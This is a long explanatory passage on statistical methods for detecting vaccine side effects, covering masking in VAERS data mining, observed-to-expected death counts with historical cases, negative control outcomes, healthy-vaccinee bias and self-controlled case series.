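| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.3 |

The lower limit is the value that λ has a 95% chance of exceeding. By convention, analysts treat a pair as an alert when this limit is above 2. The FDA's version estimates the prior from the database itself, which is why the method is called "empirical". The prior mixes two gamma distributions, so a few pairs can have a high ratio while most stay near 1. The FDA's version also uses a geometric average instead of an ordinary one.

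Someone who starts out sceptical of every vaccine–event pair and needs more than one report to change their mind reasons the same way. Rochelle Walensky, then director of the CDC, gave roughly this reason for preferring the method to PRRs. The Daily Signal's *What Federal Health Agencies Aren’t Disclosing About COVID-19 Vaccines* quotes a letter in which she told Johnson that the aim was to reduce false signals.

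### Masking

Both methods need a comparison group of reports to estimate how common an event is without the suspected effect. If another vaccine in that group causes the same event, the estimated base rate will be too high and the effect will be harder to see. Statisticians call this masking.

Suppose vaccines A and B each have 10,000 reports, 100 of them for a particular event, and all other vaccines together have 20,000 reports, 20 of them for that event. The event accounts for 1% of A's reports.

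| Comparison for vaccine A | Reports of the event | All reports | Share | A's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole database, including A | 220 | 40,000 | 0.55% | 1.8 |
| Everything except A | 120 | 30,000 | 0.4% | 2.5 |
| Everything except A and B | 20 | 20,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The FDA used the method in the first row, which calculates E from all the reports. If a vaccine accounts for a share s of all reports, its ratio n/E cannot be higher than 1/s, even if every report of the event involves that vaccine. The FDA also adjusted its scores by year, so in 2021 each COVID-19 vaccine was compared with a database made up mostly of reports about COVID-19 vaccines. If Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines each had 45% of a year's reports, neither could score above about 2.2. If both caused some event equally often and no other vaccine did, each would score only about 1.1.

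In that situation there would be no alert whether or not the vaccines caused the event. The absence of an alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not reassure anyone.

Dropping B's reports gives the right answer in the example, but only because we know that B causes the event. An analyst who picks the exclusions that make A look worst is choosing them after seeing the data. It is better to keep every report and estimate the effects of all the vaccines together, so that B's excess is attributed to B rather than to the background. In *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events*, Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2022) applied such a regression method to VAERS and found strong associations that the usual method had hidden. They add that the direction of the distortion can change as the reports change.

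### Szarfman's warning

Ana Szarfman, a co-author of the paper, was an FDA medical officer who had helped build the agency's data-mining system. On 1 March 2021 she warned Peter Marks, who then held the job that Prasad later took, that the system would mask signals for the COVID-19 vaccines. On 26 March she sent officials an analysis that DuMouchel had run with the newer method. According to *Opening Statement of Chairman Ron Johnson* (Johnson, 2026), the analysis contained 49 examples of "extreme masking" and about 25 statistically significant signals that the FDA's method had missed, including sudden cardiac death, Bell's palsy (facial paralysis) and pulmonary infarction (death of lung tissue from lack of blood).

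The FDA kept its old method. In May officials told Szarfman to hold off on producing such analyses, and by September Marks wrote that she "has been asked to cease and desist". He called her work a "major distraction" that could feed anti-vaccination rhetoric. These details come from documents that Johnson obtained by subpoena. In April 2026 the Republican majority of the Senate subcommittee he chairs published them in a report called *Unmasked*, which accused officials of having "purposely turned a blind eye". David Willman began a BMJ investigation, published in September 2026, by writing that officials had embraced an algorithm "that they knew was broken".

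Narayan Nair, who oversaw VAERS at the FDA, wrote by email in 2023 that his colleagues had known about the problem before and during the pandemic. They had discussed a new tool but thought it would be "problematic to use a brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for vaccines under emergency authorisation. They kept the method they used for every other vaccine and expected masking to fade as reports on those vaccines came in. Wiseman (2026) replies that the correction was available in software the FDA already had, and that its staff cited the 2022 paper in 2024 without using the method. He makes these points in his testimony to the subcommittee, *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions*.

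Nair's reason is a sensible one for not replacing the old method in the middle of a vaccination campaign, but a poor one for not running both. Anyone could have done a rougher check without new software by comparing Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, combined, with the non-COVID vaccines. Wiseman acknowledges that the CDC did this in some of its PRR analyses. Marks's worry about rhetoric is irrelevant to whether the signals were real.

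Officials also discussed masking more openly with each other than with the public. One draft of a paper on the vaccines' first six months warned that COVID-19 reports in the comparison group could mute the scores, particularly if both mRNA vaccines were associated with the same event. By late September 2021 a newer draft said only that associations with those vaccines "plausibly could be missed". David Menschik, who wrote most of the FDA's weekly alerts, called the rewritten passage inadequate, although his proposed replacement kept that milder sentence. According to Wiseman, the preprint warned about masking, but the version in *The Lancet* did not.

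### Was the old method worse?

A more sensitive method finds more real effects but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a database has 1,000 vaccine–event pairs, of which 10 are real effects. The old method flags 5 of the real effects and 10 of the other pairs, while the new method flags 9 of the real effects and 100 of the others. So 5 of the old method's 15 alerts are real, compared with 9 of the new method's 109. But when there is no alert, the new method divides the odds of a real effect by nine, while the old one only halves them.

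The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is general, and each side of the dispute tends to mention only half of it. Johnson treats the 25 new signals as near proof of harm, which gives far too much weight to alerts from a sensitive method. The officials repeated in public that they saw few signals, but with masking that strong, the lack of a signal for a shared side effect was almost no evidence against it.

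Some of the later alerts are also hard to take at face value. They included "dementia" and "death and sudden death" (Lucas, 2026, *Senate Report*). Dementia takes years to develop, and the first people in line for the vaccines were old, so the most likely explanation is their age. Deaths would be over-represented for the same reason, and because health workers had to report every death after a COVID-19 vaccine.

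### What other surveillance found

Myocarditis is the best test, since it is now generally accepted that mRNA vaccines cause it. The FDA's algorithm never flagged it. Wiseman gives the dates when the method of Harpaz and colleagues would have flagged it using worldwide reports. With only the correction for masking, the method produces an alert for Moderna's vaccine by 18 February 2021, ten days before Israel asked US officials about the condition and more than three months before the signal became public on 27 May. It produces no alert for Pfizer's vaccine until about 28 May, a day after the signal became public. The earlier date for Pfizer, 5 March, also requires lowering the alert threshold, a separate change that would have raised many other alerts.

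Correcting for masking could have given about three months' warning for one vaccine and none for the other. Three months may be an overestimate, because Harpaz and colleagues chose their seven events in 2022, when they already knew the myocarditis risk was real. In February 2021, the myocarditis alert would have been one among dozens.

vaxopedia.org (2026), in *The BMJ Is Once Again Providing Fuel for Anti-Vaccine Influencers*, an advocacy post, has a different explanation for the delay. Young Americans mostly got their injections from March onwards, and myocarditis usually follows the second dose, so there was little to see before May. That fits Pfizer's dates well, but it does not explain an alert for Moderna in February.

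Other analyses of VAERS and other systems detected the condition in 2021 anyway, as the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris pointed out when Tribe (2026), in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*, asked her about the BMJ investigation. She thought that discouraging scientists from testing alternatives deserved serious scrutiny, but that the failure of one method did not mean the whole safety system had collapsed.

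Unlike for myocarditis, the evidence points against a vaccine link for the three events that Johnson names from Szarfman's list. For sudden cardiac death, Heim cites a 2026 analysis from the National Institutes of Health that found no increase among healthy young adults, though that finding does not cover older people. For pulmonary infarction, which is usually caused by clots in the lungs, the best evidence is the population studies that the FDA's child-death reviewers relied on, which found no link to the vaccines. The vaxopedia.org post links to a study for each of the three events, including Bell's palsy, and concludes that there is no connection. If that is right, these were false alarms, as we should expect most alerts from a sensitive method to be.

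The evidence on stroke is less clear. The Office of Senator Ron Johnson's *PSI Chairman Johnson Reveals Further Evidence of Biden Administration Downplaying COVID-19 Vaccine* (2026) reports that, from November 2022, other surveillance systems picked up a signal for ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) among people aged 65 and over. This signal did not depend on VAERS, so masking in VAERS cannot have hidden it. In early 2023, officials cited VAERS as independent reassurance, saying it had no excess of stroke reports, but Wiseman found a signal in the CDC's own PRR analyses from July 2022.

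Evidence on later versions of the vaccines is mostly reassuring. FDA scientists followed 7.5 million people on Medicare, the US health insurance for older people, after vaccination in the 2023–24 season. Reader Supported News' *US Government Studies Into Vaccine Safety Are Being Suppressed* reports that only one of 14 outcomes chosen in advance, anaphylaxis, gave a signal, at about one case per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. A second study, of 4.2 million younger people, found only febrile seizures and myocarditis, both already on the label. Journals had accepted both papers, but in October the agency's scientists were ordered to withdraw them. CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe* quotes a health department spokesman as saying that the researchers had drawn "broad conclusions" that their data did not support. Neither study tests the 2021 signals directly,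 because the vaccine had changed and most recipients had already had earlier doses.

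## Comparing the number of deaths with the base rate

Unlike the analysts of VAERS, a health authority that knows how many people it vaccinated can work out how many deaths to expect if the vaccine is harmless, and compare that number with the deaths that occurred. Epidemiologists call this an observed-to-expected analysis. The first step is

expected count = people vaccinated × yearly base rate × days in the risk window / 365

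Suppose 10 million people with a 1% yearly risk of death get a vaccine, and the risk window is one week. If the vaccine has no effect on deaths, the expected count is 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 7/365, or about 1,918. The actual count will vary by chance, typically by about 44, the square root of the expected count for a Poisson distribution. If the vaccine kills 1 recipient in 100,000, it adds 100 deaths, and the total is about 2,018.

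The last step is to ask how probable such a total would be without the effect. For an observed count O and an expected count E, the probability of O or more events is

1 − Σ e^(−E) × E^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to O − 1

If 1,918 deaths are expected without the vaccine's effect, the probability of seeing at least 2,018 by chance is 1.2%, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the effect is about 13. These figures assume that the analyst knows the base rate exactly, but nobody does. A 10% error in the base rate changes the expected number of deaths by 192, nearly twice the number that the vaccine caused. If the analyst assumes a yearly risk of 1% and the true risk is 0.9%, the total with the effect is about 1,826, so a vaccine that killed 100 people appears to have saved 92. If the true risk is 1.1%, a harmless vaccine appears to have killed 192.

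At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the same 100 deaths are easy to notice. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for an analyst who thinks the base rate could easily be 10% too high or too low.

| Yearly risk of death | Expected deaths | Deaths with the effect | Chance of that many without it | Likelihood ratio, base rate known | Likelihood ratio, base rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
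| 1% | 1,918 | 2,018 | 1.2% | 13 | About 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 192 | 292 | 1 in 100 billion | 6 billion | Over 1,000 |

Vaccinating more people doesn't solve the problem in the first row. With 100 million recipients, the vaccine would cause 1,000 deaths and chance variation would be only about 138 deaths, but a 10% error in the base rate would change the expected number of deaths by 1,918.

Narrowing the question helps. If all 100 deaths fall in the first two days, a two-day risk window has an expected count of 548, and a 10% error is only 55 deaths. Counting only deaths from one rare cause, such as the clot in the earlier examples, helps even more. As in the pancreatitis example, the analyst has to choose the window and the cause before seeing the counts, or allow for the choice afterwards. A window that is too short will miss later deaths.

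The method is hardest to use in nursing homes. Bailey (2020) reported in *The COVID-19 Vaccine Did Not Kill Your Grandmother* that Helen Keipp Talbot, who sat on the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, had warned before the COVID-19 campaign that many residents would die soon after their injections "regardless of the vaccine". At a yearly death rate of 30%, a million residents would have about 5,800 deaths in the following week, and the imaginary vaccine would add 10.

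### Published base rates

As countries prepared to vaccinate against H1N1 influenza in 2009, Black, Eskola and colleagues published expected counts in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* so that officials could recognise coincident events. They took base rates from published studies and from medical databases in Finland, Britain and the United States, and multiplied them as above.

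| Event | Group | Expected within 1 day | Expected within 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 10 million people | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| Sudden death within an hour of first symptoms | 10 million people | 0.14 | 5.75 |
| Optic neuritis | 10 million women and girls | 2 | 86 |
| Miscarriage | 1 million pregnant women | 397 | 16,684 |

Guillain-Barré syndrome is a paralysis caused by nerve damage, and optic neuritis is an inflammation of the nerve from the eye. The miscarriage figures are probably too high, according to the paper, because they don't account for how far along each pregnancy is.

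The same paper shows how much a base rate can depend on its source. Finnish hospital records had 10.13 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 men aged 65 or over each year, and British records had 4.57. Some of that gap may come from differences in diagnosis. When researchers checked the charts behind one set of American hospital codes for the syndrome, 14% were definite cases and 31% were not cases. An analyst who removes the false cases among the vaccinated, but takes the base rate from unchecked codes like these, will expect about 45% too many cases, so a vaccine that raised the risk by 45% would appear not to raise it.

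Even careful authors can get a base rate wrong. Black and colleagues discuss four people in Israel who died after flu vaccinations in 2006, which led the government to suspend the campaign. They write that people in this high-risk group die at a rate of more than 1 in 1,000 a week, so 20 coincidental deaths might be expected within 24 hours, which implies about 140,000 vaccinated people. But *Deaths following influenza vaccination* (Kokia, Silverman and colleagues, 2007), which they cite on the episode, found that only 1 or 2 in 10,000 recipients aged 55 or over died within a week. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is close to that study's 30-day rate, so somebody may have mistaken a month for a week, although Black and colleagues may have had a sicker group in mind.

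With the lower rate, we should expect 2 to 4 deaths a day among 140,000 people instead of 20. The deaths were also more spread out than Black and colleagues thought. According to WHO's *Fatal adverse events following influenza vaccination in elderly population* (2007), they occurred between three hours and six days after the injection. Over six days we should expect 12 to 24 deaths, so four are still no sign of harm.

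*Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest* (Li, Ostropolets and colleagues, 2021) compared base rates for 15 conditions that regulators were watching during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. The study used the same computer code on 13 databases covering 126.7 million people in eight countries. The rates varied greatly with age. In one American database, heart attacks rose from 28 per 100,000 men a year at ages 18 to 34 to 1,400 above age 85. Anaphylaxis fell from 78 per 100,000 among boys aged 6 to 17 to 8 among the oldest men.

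Analysts can correct for age, but rates differed between databases even for people of the same age and sex. The rate of deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) among women aged 65 to 74 ranged from 387 per 100,000 a year in a British database to 1,443 in a database of Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Suppose a million such women have a vaccine and 700 of them have a clot within four weeks. The British rate gives about 300 expected clots, which would make the vaccine look dangerous. The Medicaid rate gives about 1,100, which would make it look protective. Some of the gap is probably real and some comes from record-keeping, since the British database left out hospital admissions. Li and colleagues recommend taking the base rate and the cases after vaccination from the same database.

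*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this method on earlier vaccines, including those for H1N1 and seasonal flu. Without adjustment for age and sex, the method missed fewer than 10% of real effects, but in some analyses it raised a false alarm for every event that the vaccine did not affect. Adjusting for age and sex, and measuring the base rate from the date of a doctor's visit, cut the false alarm rate to about 50%, still far above the 5% expected at the usual threshold.

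Another problem is that the pandemic changed the base rates. *RSV Vaccination Programme for Older Adults*, a Scottish study of a vaccine against a respiratory virus, compared rates from before the pandemic, from 2020 and from the years of COVID-19 vaccination, and looked for periods with unusual rates before choosing a base rate for each event.

### Pittsburgh, 1976

On 11 October 1976, ten days into a campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu, three people aged 71, 74 and 75 died after injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. TIME's *New Fear over Flu* reported that all three were dead within six hours. *Starting and Stopping*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's history of the campaign, adds that all had heart conditions. The county coroner, Cyril Wecht, told television reporters that a bad batch was a definite possibility. The county and nine states suspended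 vaccination.

Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, answered with a base rate. He said that 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so "we expected to see that". He was right about the national count of deaths. If 400,000 people of that age had the vaccine, about 44 would die within a day by chance, and the CDC's last count of vaccinated people who had died of other causes was 41.

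The base rate was a weaker answer to the cluster in Pittsburgh. Suppose 1,000 people in their early seventies went to that clinic in one day. At Millar's rate, we should expect 0.03 deaths among them within six hours, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 300,000. But reporters would have found three deaths within 24 hours just as alarming, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,000. If 5 million people of that age went to clinics of this size during the whole campaign, there would be 5,000 such clinic days, and at least one would be more likely than not to have three deaths within a day. The chance of a cluster within six hours would still be only about 2%. Neustadt and Fineberg call the episode "perfectly predictable", which is true of a cluster within a day.

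Data on the whole batch are better evidence about the vaccine than the cluster of deaths. A batch that killed 3 people in 1,000 would kill 60 in 20,000, which is more deaths than the CDC counted in the entire country, and laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. These facts are not evidence for or against Wecht's second suggestion, that someone at the clinic had injected the vaccine into blood vessels. Autopsies on two of the three people found heart failure, as we would expect if the deaths were coincidental, though a fatal reaction in a heart patient might look similar.

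By 14 October the states were resuming vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg blame federal officials for not telling the public about the expected deaths. The CDC's surveillance staff had anticipated deaths like these, but planners feared that a public warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated. A forecast made before the deaths would have been more convincing than the same number given afterwards, when it sounded like an excuse.

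The same campaign ended two months later after a comparison with a base rate. In November a Minnesota doctor reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination, and others followed from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The United States had an estimated 5,000 cases a year, so about 100 would be expected by chance among 40 million people within six weeks of vaccination. The CDC therefore asked neurologists in eleven states about both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer, who directed the CDC during the campaign, and Millar recall that leading epidemiologists argued over whether the excess among the vaccinated was real or came from looking harder for cases in that group. Most decided it was real. With no swine flu spreading, even a small risk outweighed the benefit, and the government stopped the programme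 on 16 December.

In 1976, doctors had a list of more than 50 events, including lightning strikes, that sometimes came before Guillain-Barré syndrome.

### Clots in the veins of the brain

In March 2021 several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events* (2021) gives the company's comparison of the reports it had with the numbers expected from the base rate. There were 15 reports of deep vein thrombosis, compared with 705 expected, and 22 reports of clots in the lungs, compared with 862 expected. The agency's safety committee called this reassuring, with many reservations.

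The low ratio of reported to expected clots was hardly evidence that the vaccine did not cause clots. No vaccine could plausibly prevent 98% of clots within weeks, so most clots must have gone unreported. If about 1 clot in 50 reached the database, a vaccine that doubled the risk of deep vein thrombosis would have produced about 30 reports instead of 15, still far fewer than the company expected.

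Doctors in Norway and Germany had meanwhile noticed a more specific pattern in patients, mostly young women, who had both clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. A low platelet count normally makes people bleed too easily. Clots in these veins, known as cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, are so rare that a few cases can exceed the number expected from the base rate.

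The agency published the base rates it used and the number of people vaccinated at each age in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), so anyone can repeat the calculation. It also listed 18 cases known by 16 March, 13 of them from this area. Three of the 18 patients were 50 or older.

| Age | People vaccinated by 7 March | Base rate per 100,000 a year | Expected within 14 days | Reported |
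|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–49 | 2.35 million | 1.7 | 1.5 | At least 10 |
| 50 and over | 3.16 million | 1.2 | 1.5 | At most 3 |

For the younger group, the European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca benefits still outweigh the risks* (2021) gives a similar expected count of 1.35. If the true expected count is 1.5, the chance of 10 or more cases is about 1 in 200,000.

Base rates for such a rare disease are very uncertain. But for 10 cases to have even a 5% chance of arising by coincidence, the expected count would have to be about 5.4, so the true base rate would have to be more than three times the rate the agency used. The agency's rates were already higher than most published estimates. By contrast, in the first example of this section, a 10% error in the base rate was enough to hide 100 deaths.

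Two other objections are more serious. The first is that publicity can prompt reports, and some of these cases were reported after the first suspensions. But under-reporting lowers the count, and the company's figures suggest that it was severe. The second is that the agency focused on this kind of clot only after seeing the cases. But even if it would have reacted the same way to any of 1,000 rare conditions, the chance that at least one of them would reach such an extreme count is only about 0.5%.

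New data soon made that objection less important. A UK government paper counted 28 cases of clots with low platelets, from Britain and elsewhere, up to 21 March. Eighteen of them were in the brain's venous sinuses, and the paper noted that nobody had yet reported such cases after any other COVID-19 vaccine. The low platelets matter because they narrow the description of the event, which lowers the number of cases expected by chance. Twelve of the 18 patients on the agency's list had low platelets. If 1 in 20 ordinary clots in the brain's veins came with low platelets, the expected number of such cases in the younger group would be less than 0.1.

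By April, the European Medicines Agency considered a causal link plausible (*COVID-19 vaccine safety update*, 2021). With 10 cases and 1.5 expected, the excess is 85% of the total, so if we know nothing else about a patient in the younger group, there is an 85% chance that the vaccine caused their clot. Low platelets would raise that to about 99%.

Doctors spotted these cases before anyone did a calculation. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of companies that make COVID-19 vaccines, reports that none of the vaccines' safety problems were first found through the monthly observed-to-expected analyses that regulators demanded. It recommends using the method to check a suspicion that has arisen in some other way. Companies have an interest in playing down a method that raises alarms about their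 products, but the paper's reasons are sound. A new syndrome has no published base rate, and companies often could not verify the cases they counted. One regulator had a company include sepsis in its search for a rare inflammatory syndrome that can follow COVID-19, and the result was meaningless because sepsis is hundreds of times more common.

### Sudden deaths in infancy

A base rate for the whole year is usually accurate enough for a given week for adults, but not for babies, because some of their risks change greatly from month to month. Sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, is rare in the first weeks of life, most common between two and four months, and rare again after six months. Many countries give babies their first vaccines at about two months and the next doses over the following few months. Deaths and vaccinations would therefore cluster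 at the same ages even if neither affected the other.

Suppose 1 baby in 2,500 dies this way, which is close to the American figure, and half of these deaths are spread evenly between the ages of two and four months. Among a million babies vaccinated at two months, about 23 would die within a week by coincidence. Someone who spread all 400 deaths per million babies evenly over the first year would expect fewer than 8, and would conclude that a harmless vaccine had tripled the risk.

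With the same assumptions, if 3.5 million American babies a year have their two-month vaccines on time, about 11 will die within a day of them by chance. The parents of a girl who died within hours of her two-month injections took their case to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims of vaccine injury. They argued that the vaccines had injured her brain, while the government pointed to the coroner's finding of sudden unexplained death. The timing alone could not distinguish her death from those expected by chance.

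Population studies compare vaccinated babies with unvaccinated babies of the same age. According to *Is a Journal Hiding the Link Between Vaccines and SIDS*, from the pro-vaccination campaign group Voices for Vaccines, some of these studies found no change in SIDS risk after vaccination and others found a lower risk. The lower risk may have more to do with which families vaccinate on time than with the vaccines.

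Severe epilepsy can also begin at the age of vaccination. Jake Scott's *A gap is not a finding*, published by CIDRAP, describes a 2006 study of 14 children who had a seizure within 72 hours of a whooping cough vaccine and then developed epilepsy that never improved. Doctors had blamed the vaccine. Eleven of the 14 had a mutation in SCN1A, a gene that helps control electrical signals in the brain, and in every case where researchers could test the parents, neither had it. The mutation arose before birth, so the vaccine could not have caused it.

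The vaccine could still have triggered the first seizure, perhaps by causing a fever. A later study of 40 children with such mutations found that those whose first seizure came on the day of a vaccination or the day after had started having seizures about eight weeks earlier than the rest, and fared no worse afterwards. Part of that gap would arise even if vaccines triggered no seizures, because vaccinations are given early in infancy, so seizures that coincide with them are early too. If the rest of the gap is real, a two-day risk window would contain more first seizures than expected, but a window of several months might not, because the vaccine would only have brought forward seizures that were coming anyway.

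## Unrelated deaths as a check on cohort studies

Vaccinated babies may have a lower risk of sudden death because of the families they are born into. Any cohort study of a vaccine can have this kind of problem, since people mostly decide for themselves whether to be vaccinated. Deaths that the vaccine cannot affect help to detect this problem. If vaccinated people die in accidents much less often than unvaccinated people, the two groups must differ in some way besides vaccination, and that difference may have changed their other death rates too.

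Unrelated deaths cancelled out of the likelihood ratio earlier because their expected number was the same under every hypothesis. In a cohort study, we also have to consider the possibility that one group was healthier or more careful to begin with, in which case we would expect different numbers of accidental deaths in the two groups.

Epidemiologists call accidents used this way a negative control outcome. The term became popular after a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and two colleagues, who took the idea from laboratory scientists. An experimenter may repeat an experiment without the key ingredient, and any effect that still appears must come from something else. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives the two conditions for a valid control outcome. The exposure must not affect it, and it must have the same sources of bias as the outcome under study.

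### Correcting a ratio

Suppose a study follows a million vaccinated and a million unvaccinated people for a year.

| Cause of death | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1,800 | 2,000 | 0.9 |
| Accidents | 300 | 500 | 0.6 |

The first row suggests that the vaccine prevents a tenth of heart deaths. But suppose that whatever makes accidents rarer among the vaccinated makes heart deaths rarer by the same factor. We should then expect 2,000 × 0.6 = 1,200 heart deaths among the vaccinated if the vaccine has no effect. There were 1,800, so the vaccine has raised the number by half. In general,

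observed ratio = true ratio × bias

The true ratio for accidents is 1, so the observed 0.6 is all bias. Dividing the observed ratio for heart deaths by this bias gives a corrected ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

We cannot tell from the heart deaths alone whether the vaccine prevents 10% of them in two similar groups or causes 50% more when the vaccinated group starts with 0.6 times the risk of the other, because the expected ratio is 0.9 either way. But accidental deaths would favour the second explanation by 12.5 to 1 even in a study a tenth of the size, with 30 among the vaccinated and 50 among the unvaccinated, provided the analyst had named the factor of 0.6 in advance.

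The correction adds uncertainty. The 95% interval for the corrected ratio runs from about 1.3 to 1.8 in the large study and from 0.9 to 2.5 in the small one.

It also depends heavily on the second condition. Suppose the vaccine does nothing, but 10% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated are frail, and frailty makes a heart death 10 times as likely and a fatal accident 3 times as likely. The ratio is then 0.51 for heart deaths and 0.75 for accidents. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.68, so a useless vaccine seems to prevent nearly a third of heart deaths. The error can also go the other way. If people who refuse the vaccine drive recklessly but have an average risk of heart death, the ratio might be 0.6 for accidents and 1 for heart deaths, and the correction would make a harmless vaccine appear to raise the risk of heart death by 67%.

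Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that the control can be biased when the main result is not, and vice versa. A control with a ratio near 1 may have two biases that cancel, or too few events to reveal a bias. Researchers also rarely explain in print why the control should share the bias of the main outcome. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% did so.

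Schuemie and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using many controls at once, 50 in one application. If the ratios for 50 outcomes that the vaccine cannot affect mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.4, a ratio of 1.3 for the suspected outcome is not unusual, no matter how many deaths it is based on. This requires less of each control, but the set as a whole must still represent the biases that matter.

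### Healthier people get vaccinated

The best-known use of a negative control in vaccine research compares periods instead of causes of death. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) covered 72,527 people aged 65 or older over eight years, and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated before, during and after each flu season. A flu vaccine can't prevent flu deaths when there is no flu, so any apparent benefit before the season must be bias.

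| Period | Relative risk of death, vaccinated versus unvaccinated | Relative risk of hospital admission for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The vaccine's apparent benefit was largest when there was no influenza for it to prevent. According to the paper, the bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit during the influenza season. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses moved all the ratios further from 1.

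The bias fades with time, so dividing 0.56 by 0.39 does not correct for it. The result, 1.44, would wrongly imply that the vaccine raised winter deaths by 44%. The geometric midpoint between 0.39 and 0.74 is 0.54, close to the 0.56 in the middle row, so a steadily fading bias with no measurable vaccine effect fits the figures well. Flu vaccines could still save lives. If flu causes 1 winter death in 20, even a perfect vaccine would lower the winter death rate by only 5%, too little to detect next to a bias of this size.

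A few very ill people are enough to make a vaccine appear to prevent unrelated deaths. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 old people will die in the next month, and that 400 of those are already so ill that nobody vaccinates them. Of the other 99,600 people, 60% get the vaccine, which has no effect on deaths. Then 360 of the 59,760 vaccinated people die, or 0.6%, compared with 640 of the 40,240 unvaccinated people, or 1.6%. The death rate among the vaccinated is 0.38 times the rate among the unvaccinated because of just 0.4% of the population. The difference fades over time because those 400 people soon die.

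Epidemiologists call this healthy-vaccinee bias. Better information about frailty can sometimes remove it. In a 2008 *Lancet* study reported by MDedge, flu vaccination seemed to lower the risk of pneumonia by 40% before flu season. The effect almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for frailty and illness.

Studies of COVID-19 vaccines found the same kind of result. Xu and colleagues (2023) counted deaths from causes other than COVID-19 among members of several US health plans. The vaccinated died at roughly half the rate of the comparison group, even after adjustment for illness and use of health care. A vaccine against one virus can hardly halve deaths from everything else, though some of these deaths may have been unrecognised COVID-19. In France, *COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination and 4-Year All-Cause Mortality* (2025) used national health records for people aged 18 to 59. The vaccinated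 had a lower risk of death from any cause, and their mortality was 29% lower in the first six months.

Such figures can't prove that the vaccines don't raise mortality, though people cite them as proof. If healthy-vaccinee bias alone would have produced a ratio of 0.6, then the French ratio of 0.71 implies that the vaccine increased deaths by 18%. If the bias alone would have produced 0.8, the vaccine prevented 11% of deaths. The comparison between causes of death is more reassuring than the total. A vaccine that killed mainly by damaging the heart would raise the ratio for heart deaths above the ratios for other causes, and a large effect of that kind should be visible even if the whole vaccinated group is unusually healthy.

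### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can also avoid comparing healthy people with sick ones by comparing each person with themselves at another time. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington developed in the 1990s for research on vaccine safety, does this using only people who had the event.

Suppose a person has a base rate of λ events a day, and an analyst observes them for T days, of which w are in the risk window. If the vaccine multiplies the rate by ρ in the window, the expected number of events is λρw inside it and λ(T − w) outside it. For someone who had one event, the probability that it fell inside the window is

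ρw / (ρw + T − w)

Because λ cancels, anything about a person that stays the same throughout, such as sex, genes or a long-standing illness, cannot bias the result.

The likelihood for the whole study is the product of one such factor for each event. A person with no events contributes no factors, so the analyst can leave out millions of such people without changing the likelihood. In the report's first example, 100,000 survivors multiplied the odds by 0.37 because the analyst knew the base rate. Here λ is unknown and can differ for everyone, so a person with no events may have a λ close to zero, whatever ρ is.

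For example, suppose 100 people have a seizure within 140 days of vaccination, and the risk window is the first 14 days. If the vaccine has no effect, we should expect 10 of the seizures in the window. If there are 25, the estimate of ρ is (25/14) / (75/126) = 3, and the likelihood ratio for ρ = 3 against ρ = 1 is about 10,000. The method estimates only the ratio ρ. To find the number of extra seizures per million people, the analyst also has to know how many people had the vaccine.

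Death breaks two of the method's assumptions. The first is that the event does not affect later exposure, but people cannot be vaccinated after they die. If the analyst includes the time before vaccination, the vaccinated will have no deaths in that period, and any vaccine will seem to increase the risk of death infinitely. The second assumption is that the event does not cut the observation short.

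The second problem can make every vaccine look perfectly safe. Suppose the analyst counts each person's observation time from vaccination to death. Someone who died on day 3 was observed only inside the window, so the probability that the death fell inside it is 1 whatever ρ is. For someone who died on day 100, the probability that the death fell outside the window is 86 / (14ρ + 86), which is highest when ρ is 0. The best estimate of ρ is therefore 0 if at least one death falls outside the window, however many fall inside it.

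The fix is to count follow-up from vaccination to the planned end, day 140, even for people who died earlier. The death on day 3 then contributes 14ρ / (14ρ + 126), which is correct because, on the day of the injection, that person could have died on any of the 140 days. The method is accurate when few people die. In a nursing home where 30% die each year, deaths are slightly more common early in the period because more residents are still alive then, so a harmless vaccine would have an estimated ρ of 1.07.

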